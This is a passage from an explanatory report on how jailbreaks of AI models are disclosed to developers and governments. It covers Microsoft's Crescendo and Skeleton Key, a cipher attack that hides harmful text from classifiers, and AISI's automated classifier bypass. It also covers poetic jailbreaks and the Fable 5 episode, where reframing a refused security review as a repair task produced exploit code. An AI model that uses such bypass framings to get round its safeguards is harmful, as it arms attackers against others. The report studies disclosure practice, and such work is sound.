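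Microsoft also had products to sell. In its post on Skeleton Key, it recommended four kinds of protection, naming one of its own products or services for three of them and linking to its own guidance for the fourth. It then devoted a section to security tools for Azure customers. Microsoft was more restrained in its Crescendo post, but still offered Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial filter, as an example of a defence. A company that sells security products benefits when customers believe that the protections built into models are unreliable, so it has an incentive to publish frightening results and give them memorable names.

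The choice of models to name also suited Microsoft. Its list of seven affected models contains none of its own products, although it says it updated Copilot to limit the effect of the attack. A customer would learn that Google's and Anthropic's models had failed and that Microsoft had dealt with the problem. Anthropic, by contrast, ran most of its many-shot jailbreaking experiments on Claude and illustrated its post with Claude's failures. Anthropic may have gained a reputation for candour, but the post is hard to see as an attack on competitors.

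Microsoft's advice could be right despite its commercial motive. If Russinovich is right that nobody can fix the models themselves, filters around the models are one of the few protections left, and a company that believed this might well build and recommend them. Microsoft also wanted its competitors' models to be safe for reasons of its own. It built Copilot on OpenAI's technology and offered other companies' models to customers through Azure, so a jailbreak of one of those models could also cause problems for Microsoft.

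Both companies reply that sharing speeds up a fix for everyone. Anthropic hoped that wider awareness would speed up work on a mitigation, and Microsoft wrote that companies could make AI safer by working together and sharing the flaws they find. Both also shared some of what they had learned about defence. Anthropic reported which mitigations had failed in its tests and which had shown promise. Microsoft explained that a filter should examine the whole conversation and not only the latest message, which competitors could do without buying anything.

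The best evidence for this reply is that one company improved its filters with help from the Crescendo team. But this happened during the embargo, so it supports warning competitors more than it supports publishing. The case for publishing rests on the benefit to people the notices did not reach, including smaller developers, academics and the many businesses that build products on other companies' models. Microsoft addressed much of its Skeleton Key post to those businesses, which could add their own filters without waiting for a developer to retrain its model.

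A company that found a jailbreak could also stay silent, fix its own product and let competitors take the blame when somebody else published the attack. The main commercial reason to warn them is that a competitor may find the next jailbreak. Microsoft's researchers reported Crescendo to Anthropic during the same period that Anthropic was briefing other developers about many-shot jailbreaking, so each company had some reason to treat the other well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later made such exchanges more formal.

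### Missing dates and replies

Neither company has published when it notified each recipient in any of the three cases, so the public cannot tell whether one competitor heard weeks before another, or whether Microsoft's partner OpenAI heard first. CERT/CC's 2025 advisory shows that such a record is possible, since it gives a separate date for almost every company involved.

The only known account of the companies' replies comes from Microsoft and its researchers, who said the companies had received the Crescendo reports, raised no objection and were working on their own platforms. The posts and papers contain no statement from a recipient and do not identify any change that a particular competitor made. In 2023, by contrast, the New York Times obtained comments from three of the companies that had been sent the suffix attack.

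In 2026 Microsoft described a flaw in an Anthropic coding tool that could have exposed customers' secret keys. Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic privately, and its post names the version in which Anthropic dealt with the problem, so customers can check whether they have that version. The accounts of the three jailbreaks give the other companies' customers nothing comparable to check.

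## Outside researchers and public institutes reporting to developers in 2025 and 2026

Most people outside the AI companies who find jailbreaks don't have colleagues at those companies to call. Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University reported one jailbreak to three companies in the spring of 2026 and logged what happened. OpenAI replied within days. Anthropic responded only after he wrote to individual researchers there, and his log contains no reply from Google.

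### One jailbreak, three companies

The jailbreak disguises harmful text so that safeguard classifiers do not recognize it. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that the jailbreak worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though much better on some than on others.

He tried Anthropic first, sending a report to the company's user safety email address in April and again on 20 May. He received no meaningful feedback and found no other place to report a jailbreak. He then found the email addresses of Anthropic safety researchers in their published papers and wrote to them individually. One replied, and he sent that researcher a detailed report on two Claude models. The researcher assured him that it would go to the relevant teams.

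On 20 May he also filled in OpenAI's form for reporting content. Its support staff replied within days, and he gave them a word-for-word transcript of a jailbroken conversation with GPT-5.5 and a detailed explanation. They thanked him and passed the findings to the teams responsible. On the same day he reported the jailbreak to Google twice through Gemini's reporting tool, with details and screenshots, but nobody replied.

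The strength of the attack does not explain these differences. In five attempts on each model, Rivasseau's attack succeeded every time on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only once on GPT-5.5 unless he combined it with Microsoft's Crescendo jailbreak. Google therefore had more cause for concern than OpenAI. Anthropic may have had a reason to give the report low priority, since it was already planning to retire Claude Sonnet 4, the model on which the attack worked best, and Rivasseau himself calls his result on the newer Sonnet 4.5 more of a proof of concept than a usable jailbreak. Anthropic could still have explained this to him in a brief reply.

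The developers' replies also did not reliably show whether they had changed anything. Google had not written back by 5 June, but Gemini 3 Flash seemed to Rivasseau to be giving shorter answers with less harmful detail by then. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model that does not let users switch off the reasoning step before an answer. Rivasseau had told his contact there that requiring this step was the easiest way to stop the attack. He "would like to believe" that his report played a role, but admits that developers were already moving in this direction. If he wrote to his contact after 20 May, as the order of his account suggests, Anthropic had less than three weeks to act on his advice before the release. He records no change at OpenAI, which gave him the best response.

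The paper came out in September, between three and a half and four and a half months after the reports of 20 May. The Crescendo team allowed three months. Rivasseau seems to have chosen the longer period himself, because he mentions no agreement with any of the companies about a date. He published the method but kept his code private, and plans to release the code only when mitigations have made it useless. The last dated entry in his log is from 9 June, so it may leave out replies that came over the summer.

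### Where an outsider can send a report

Rich Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with xAI, though Rivasseau may have picked the wrong inbox at Anthropic. xAI excludes problems with a model's behaviour from its bounty programme and tells people to email a safety address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on making a chemical weapon. He got only an automated response.

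In their August 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this episode and survey the ways to report a jailbreak to each leading developer.

| Developer | Route for jailbreak reports | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | The bounty programme requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement; the cyber programme covers one model and pays nothing |
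| OpenAI | Bounty programme for the same four kinds of weapon | Requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside its products | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Only an automated response to Barton-Cooper |
| Meta | None named | Excludes jailbreaks from flaw reporting |

A person who finds a jailbreak for weapons instructions can therefore apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty programme, but has no formal alternative if the company turns them down or they do not want to sign its agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that there is no safe way to disclose outside these programmes. Rivasseau's experience with OpenAI suggests that this is a little too strong. He reported through an ordinary content form, got a reply, and was free to publish afterwards. But he could not have known in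 advance that the form would work, and a similar attempt at Google failed.

Google relies on its products' reporting tools instead of a disclosure programme because it thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Google's reason is a better argument against a fixed repair deadline than against a reporting channel. Even a company that expects to spend years on a problem needs to know which attacks work, and it can acknowledge a report without promising a fix. Google could better defend its position by pointing to the work of sorting and answering a large number of reports, many of them trivial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply also supports having a channel, since developers need some way to get the few examples.

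Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's tools. One lets a user give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe or say that the model took a harmful action, but it does not confirm receipt or let the user track the report. The other is a form for complaints about unlawful content, on which Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. They object that users can report only particular responses and can't explain the method behind them. Rivasseau included "details" with his screenshots, so there may be some room for an explanation. Even so, a tool for flagging individual bad answers is poorly suited to reporting an attack that can produce thousands of them.

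Researchers also take a legal risk by reporting. Testing whether a model will produce harmful material usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who look for software flaws in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this protection may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme. A report with screenshots could then be used as evidence against the researcher who sent it.

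Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports deliberately. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer that documents its models' risks creates evidence that could help people sue it for negligence. As a sign that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, a position it later retreated from. However, OpenAI also answered Rivasseau within days in May. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, but in this small sample it does not predict which companies will be silent. Having too few staff to read reports would explain xAI's automated response just as well.

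Both writers work in the field they want to reform and would benefit from the changes they propose. This matters more for their claims about why companies behave as they do than for their description of the channels, which anyone can check against the companies' websites.

They also cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. In its Summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored C+ for risk assessment, Meta D+ and SpaceXAI D−. The grades only partly match the survey. Google DeepMind scored the same as the two companies with bounty programmes for jailbreaks, presumably because the category covers much more than how a company receives reports.

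### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Reporting went much more smoothly for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its post from early 2026, introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks that get past safeguard classifiers. AISI had tested the method on classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI and shared the results with both companies before publishing.

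Anthropic and OpenAI both developed mitigations specifically for this attack, and were still working with the institute to improve and test their defences when the post appeared. They also checked the institute's claims about the attack. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against its classifiers, and that this one would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed a similar claim about its input classifier for GPT-5. Rivasseau and Barton-Cooper report nothing comparable from any developer.

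The institute explained the general idea in public but withheld some details of the algorithm, the attack strings and the code. Zou and colleagues did nearly the opposite in 2023, releasing their program but withholding some of the strings it produced. The institute's approach probably did more to delay others from reproducing the attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help, so an outsider with only the public description would presumably need longer.

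UK AISI doesn't say when it notified the companies. If the researcher who reproduced the attack worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, that company must have known about it for at least several weeks. The institute also doesn't mention telling any other developer, although it writes that the attack has implications for anyone trying to secure an AI system. Its general advice to them was to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

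The institute had advantages over an independent researcher. It had spent two years testing leading AI companies' safeguards and helping to improve them, so it knew whom to contact. It ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, presumably by arrangement with the companies. More than 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers before the institute's automated method beat them. A company might well have responded quickly to that result whoever sent it.

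The institute is the source for what the companies did, and it has some reason to be polite about them because it depends on their cooperation. Its account is still more specific than most, because it includes what each company confirmed, and either company could object if that were wrong.

Gleave's experience suggests that a good relationship with developers gives a researcher limited influence over them. His organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release, and he knows people at other companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the companies listen to him, but they dispute how serious his findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. They also do not guarantee action on any particular finding.

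### Two reports through CERT/CC

David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to CERT/CC, which notified seven developers, so the two did not need their own contacts at every company. CERT/CC combined their reports in the 2025 advisory described in the first section.

The only reply on public record came from DeepSeek, on 27 March 2025, three weeks after it received the notice. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, which may be why the other companies did not respond formally, though some may have replied privately.

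DeepSeek responded to the report but said little about the advisory's main concern, which was whether the model would give people dangerous instructions. The example it had received apparently included "internal parameters" and a "system prompt", the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so no real information had leaked, which may be correct. It therefore classed the problem as an ordinary jailbreak, though it promised to keep improving the model's protection.

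The advisory's status entries add to the confusion. They list DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, although the advisory's text names DeepSeek among the services on which it worked. They list the other six companies as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. A customer who read only these entries would think that DeepSeek was safe and that nobody knew about the rest. CERT/CC designed such entries for software, where a vendor can usually say whether its product contains the faulty code. The entries do not work well when a developer accepts that an attack succeeds but denies that this is a vulnerability.

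### HiddenLayer and the poetry researchers

On 24 April 2025, the day before CERT/CC published its advisory, the security company HiddenLayer announced a universal jailbreak of its own. *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), a follow-up post on HiddenLayer's website, says the jailbreak worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others. Neither the announcement nor the follow-up mentions that HiddenLayer told any of these companies in advance. *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* (Tangermann), an article on the news site Futurism, doesn't mention any notice to developers or response from them either.

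HiddenLayer may have notified the developers without saying so. But a company that had given notice would normally want readers to know, particularly when it was claiming that anyone with a keyboard could now get dangerous instructions from almost any model. The omission is some evidence that HiddenLayer didn't notify them, but not enough to be confident.

Sestito argues that developers would find the problem extremely difficult to mitigate, because retraining a model to resist one trick tends to leave room for another and can make the model worse at legitimate tasks. This could justify skipping the notice, since an embargo seems to have little point if no fix is coming. However, Sestito then recommends HiddenLayer's own product, which monitors a model from outside and is supposed to catch attacks without retraining. If that kind of protection works, developers could have used a few weeks'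 warning to add their own. The post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of the product. HiddenLayer had the same commercial incentive as Microsoft did with Skeleton Key, but Microsoft said it had warned the affected companies.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), mostly based at the Italian company DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome, say they told all the developers about another widely reported jailbreak. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, they tested harmful requests written as verse on 25 models from nine companies. Twenty handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The paper leaves out operational details and illustrates the form with a harmless verse about baking a cake, so readers don't see the tested prompts, though they can learn the idea from the title alone.

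According to Euronews (2025), the researchers who studied poetic jailbreaks contacted all the companies before publishing to warn them and give them the full dataset. By 1 December, only Anthropic had responded, confirming that it was reviewing the study. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* attributes the same claim to Piercosma Bisconti, the paper's first author, so he is probably the source for both articles.

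His co-author Prandi gave The Verge a somewhat different account, which survives in a repost, techyes' *Ai chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*. He said that not all the companies had responded and declined to say which had. He described the reactions as mixed and said none of the companies seemed very concerned, which implies that more than one replied. Other companies may have answered after Bisconti spoke to reporters, or Bisconti may have counted only substantive replies. Prandi also said the team had told the police, which it was required to do because of some of the material the models produced.

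Prandi guessed that the companies receive several such warnings every day, though he was in no position to know. If he is right, that would explain why a report about nine companies' models, backed by a full dataset, produced so little reaction. An employee with a queue of reports would have trouble quickly telling a universal jailbreak from a single odd answer. None of these articles gives the addresses the team used or the number of days it waited, so the team may also have sent its warnings to inboxes that nobody reads.

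### Why some reports got through

Rivasseau sent two messages about a jailbreak to Anthropic's official address without result, but a message to one researcher there led to a promise to circulate the report. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison of reporting routes, because the company and the jailbreak stayed the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly write that they had to approach contacts on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings.

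Anyone can find these contacts without knowing them personally, as Rivasseau did by reading the top of research papers. But only one of the researchers he approached answered, and that person had no obvious duty to. If that person had been on holiday, Rivasseau might have logged two unresponsive companies instead of one. The method would also stop working if many people used it, since researchers would soon ignore the messages.

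A named channel helped when its staff could reply and forward the report, as OpenAI's support staff did. xAI also had a named channel, as did Anthropic and Google in a loose sense, but the people who used them got no useful answer. The staff probably mattered more than the form's design. OpenAI's form was not specific to jailbreaks, and Rivasseau's first submission only had to start a conversation in which he could supply the transcript.

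An institution's name seems to have mattered less than a history of working with developers. Rivasseau was affiliated with McGill and the poetry team with a large Italian university, yet most of the companies they wrote to apparently did not reply at first. CERT/CC is well known to security teams, but only one of the seven developers it notified has a statement on record. UK AISI got mitigations, confirmation of its claims and continuing joint work. It had already worked with AI companies for two years, but its result was also unusually alarming, so this case doesn't show which of the two explains the response.

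These accounts come from six groups of finders, and the finders or their coordinator wrote or supplied almost all of them. People whose reports are ignored have a reason to complain in public, while those who get a good response through a bounty programme may be barred from discussing it. The public cases could therefore make developers look less responsive than they are. They could also make developers look more responsive, because a researcher who gives up after an unanswered email may never write about it.

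Barton-Cooper and Rivasseau each provide a well-documented example of a serious report to a large AI company going unanswered, and either one is enough to show that this can happen. The cases don't show how often it happens, or that OpenAI is generally better at answering than Google. That comparison depends on one researcher who used two different kinds of tool on the same day. The companies could count how many jailbreak reports arrive by each route and how many get an answer, but none of these accounts includes such figures.

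## The 2026 Claude Fable 5 report that reached the US government

Rivasseau and Barton-Cooper struggled to get a response from some developers. By contrast, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 drew a quick response from the US government. The White House heard about it two days after the model's release, and a day later the government restricted the model so severely that Anthropic withdrew it from every customer.

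Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organizations that use the model to protect their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

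### From release to return

Anthropic gives most of the dates in two posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The rest come from Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
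| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions the jailbreak to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source close to the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations |
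| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Herrera and Nolan report that talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

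Reports differ on how the finding reached the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to officials during a call about something else, then took their advice to tell Bessent. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, Amazon was answering a customer's question rather than bypassing Anthropic.

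Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on 11 and 12 June. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. But Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The other callers may have expressed a more general worry, as Jassy did when he told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

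### When Anthropic knew, and what it had seen

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, but they do not give a date or say what Amazon sent. Three days after the directive, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fix this code* that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

Amazon's researchers were testing the newly released model, so they presumably reported nothing before 9 June. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. Anthropic therefore had the report for at most about three days before the government acted, and at most about two before Jassy spoke to officials. Even the companies that received the suffix attack in 2023 may have had longer.

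By then Anthropic knew how the jailbreak worked. It said in its 12 June statement that it had reviewed the written report and a demonstration of the technique. It did not say who supplied them, though Amazon is the obvious candidate. In the same statement it complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and CNAS repeats that phrase as if this were all the evidence Anthropic had. The government had not explained to Anthropic why this jailbreak threatened national security, and the directive did not explain it either.

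CNAS says that the government acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

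The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. The source close to Anthropic said officials had given no earlier sign that they saw a national security threat. An official told Axios the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, citing Politico, reports that the effort lasted about 24 hours. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security matter until the afternoon.

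Either way, Anthropic had seen the technique, considered it minor and left the model available until the government forced it to act. It could not realistically have produced a fix within a 90-minute deadline. It eventually deployed a new classifier, announced on 30 June, but on the day of the directive its only quick option was to withdraw the model.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed outside account of Amazon's report. She runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it.

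The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers presented the task as a repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris does not think the researchers bypassed a safeguard in any meaningful sense. Finding, repairing and testing are everyday work for defenders, and she says helping with this work is the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

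The technique counts as a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since the model refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic says this could happen without much danger because it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. In Anthropic's view, the technique got the model to do work that was blocked only as a precaution, and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

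Anthropic's own description became somewhat more serious. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The later account fits better with Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, in which several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on such demonstrations. Security teams use these demonstrations to understand flaws, but attackers can use them too.

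The best argument that the finding was minor comes from Anthropic's tests of other models. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had lost its newest product because of the claim it was testing, so the results would be more convincing if someone else had repeated the tests.

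By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls, and Kahn reports that they made the same comparison. But Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter, though good evidence of what other models can do, is weak evidence of what Amazon found. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

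The officials who disagreed have published much less. They maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities but released no tests. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this trade-off, although she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique at all. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

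During the same days, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics, and posted what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic rejected the claim, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which relays reporting by SecurityWeek. Anthropic traces the directive to Amazon's report, not to these posts.

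### A new place to report cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a commercial platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also promised that a team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Rivasseau had struggled to reach Anthropic that spring, so a monitored channel was an improvement, at least for people who find cyber jailbreaks.

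Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a non-disclosure agreement only for Anthropic's older bounty programme. Whether a programme requires one matters most when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, since a researcher bound to secrecy could not warn those companies. Anthropic does not explain in either of its announcements when participants may publish or whom else they may tell.

Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts", and share the new safeguards with them for testing. Someone who reports a serious jailbreak should therefore expect the US government to hear about it. Some researchers will welcome this, but those who live in other countries or distrust the current administration may want to know it before they report one.

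### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic also published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic designed the scale so that developers and governments could discuss risk in the same terms, but the four criteria behind the score could also help a researcher decide whom to notify and what to publish.

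Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If the gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other features. A developer would then have little reason to alert a government, and publication would add little danger. The score can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. An embargo can therefore lose its purpose once other tools can do the same thing, even if the developer never blocks the jailbreak.

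Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A researcher could reasonably tell only the developer about a narrow jailbreak, but a broad one gives more reason to warn others who might have to defend themselves. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack. If it takes very little, withholding the exact prompts isn't enough.

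The last criterion, discoverability, depends partly on what the researcher does. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but if a developer deals with the highest scores first, a jailbreak posted online will get attention before an equally powerful one that a researcher has kept confidential while waiting for a reply.

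The scale also doesn't specify who does the scoring. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, which the officials who demanded the model's withdrawal are unlikely to have accepted. The draft lets a developer raise the final level above the calculated score but not lower it. A developer could still choose a low score in the first place.

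### Whether to tell a government early

The case for telling a government is that a developer decides whether its model stays available, but other people bear much of the risk. If a jailbreak helps someone attack a hospital or a bank, the victims had no say in that decision, and the developer stood to lose money and customers by withdrawing the model. A government can warn likely targets, call on its own experts and, if necessary, compel the developer to act. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. While protesting against the directive, it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process with a basis in law.

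Some of the events support this view. Anthropic was judging the seriousness of a flaw in its own product, and it decided to leave the model available. It built the new classifier after the government intervened, and with the government's help. It might have built one anyway, but on 12 June it was arguing that the technique did not justify a recall, and it announced no plan to block the technique.

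However, the case is a poor example of a developer delaying. Anthropic had held the report for at most three days, and CERT/CC gives software vendors 45 days. The risk to the public is also unproven, since nobody has shown that Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get from a weaker model.

This case gives stronger support to opponents of early notice, who worry that a government will act before anyone has tested the claim. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversations and the directive. Agencies may have run tests in that time, but they have not published any. The only official test results on record come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and only Anthropic has described them. It says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

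A person who reports a jailbreak also can't control what else the government uses it for. Amazon's finding reached officials who already had other reasons to act against Anthropic. The administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the directive really rested on security concerns. Sacks denied that it was connected to the military dispute.

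The directive may also discourage future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies could become less open with the government. Outside researchers might also hesitate to report a problem, especially if they want the developer to fix it without millions of people losing the product. This is still a prediction, and some researchers may instead conclude that contacting the government is more effective than emailing a developer.

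CNAS proposes a procedure that would address much of the objection. CAISI and the NSA would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, test them on other developers' models and rate the risk before the government chose a response. The two agencies would also authorize public disclosure, which is more troubling for researchers. CERT/CC lets finders publish whenever they like, but a government that could withhold permission might keep an embarrassing jailbreak secret for years.

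The White House launched a clearinghouse for software flaws in July. Axios had expected it to handle jailbreak reports too, but Moussouris describes its work as covering open-source software and critical infrastructure. Jassy had taken Amazon's finding to the Treasury Secretary, whose department does not test AI models. A technical team could have started by trying the same tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5, and would probably have learned within hours whether Fable 5 added any new capability.

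## How often papers report notifying developers, and what conferences require

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who had a reason to tell their story, whereas an audit also counts the teams that said nothing. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In nine of them (17%), the researchers had bypassed a model's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse. None of the nine reported telling the model's developer.

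### An audit of hacking-agent papers

Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, for example to break into a server or gain administrator rights. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits. Happe and Cito also build such attack systems themselves.

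On 8 June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of 215 results. Scopus misses many preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, so ten days later they screened 186 papers that cited two early and influential ones, and added 19.

Happe then coded each paper on eleven points that he and Cito had drawn from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of security conferences. They discussed difficult cases. They also had two language models code the papers with the same instructions, and reviewed every disagreement themselves.

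One of the eleven points was what researchers did about guardrails.

| What the paper reported | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| No bypass | 42 |
| A bypass, with no mention of telling the developer | 9 |
| A model chosen because its guardrails were weak | 3 |
| A bypass that the researchers reported to the developer | 0 |

Of the 54 papers, 17% used a bypass, and none of those mentioned notifying developers.

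Three other papers described contacting a model's developer, but about dangerous abilities the researchers had observed. Those teams evidently knew how to reach a developer and thought a warning was worthwhile. Only one paper reported new software flaws, and its authors disclosed them to the vendors. Happe and Cito, whose own 2023 paper is among the nine, infer that researchers in this field see a guardrail bypass as a by-product of getting their agent to work, and so don't think of it as something to report.

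Peer review made little difference to the rate, which was 23% for the Scopus papers and 21% for the preprints, counting the papers that chose a weakly guarded model.

The audit also found that researchers acknowledged in 31 papers (57%) that others could misuse their agent, but reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code, in only eight (15%), though in 91% they described how they had protected their own laboratory from the agent. An ethics section that discusses misuse is therefore poor evidence that the researchers warned anyone.

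### How far the audit applies to jailbreaks

These bypasses are jailbreaks, but the papers are about hacking. A researcher who has spent months on a jailbreak is much more likely to think the developer should hear about it, as the three academic teams from 2023 did. The audit therefore probably understates how often jailbreak papers report notifying the developer.

The sample of nine papers is also small. Even if one in four such papers mentioned telling the developer, a sample of nine would contain no mention about 8% of the time. The result is good evidence that reporting a bypass was not routine in this field, but nine papers are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from 10%.

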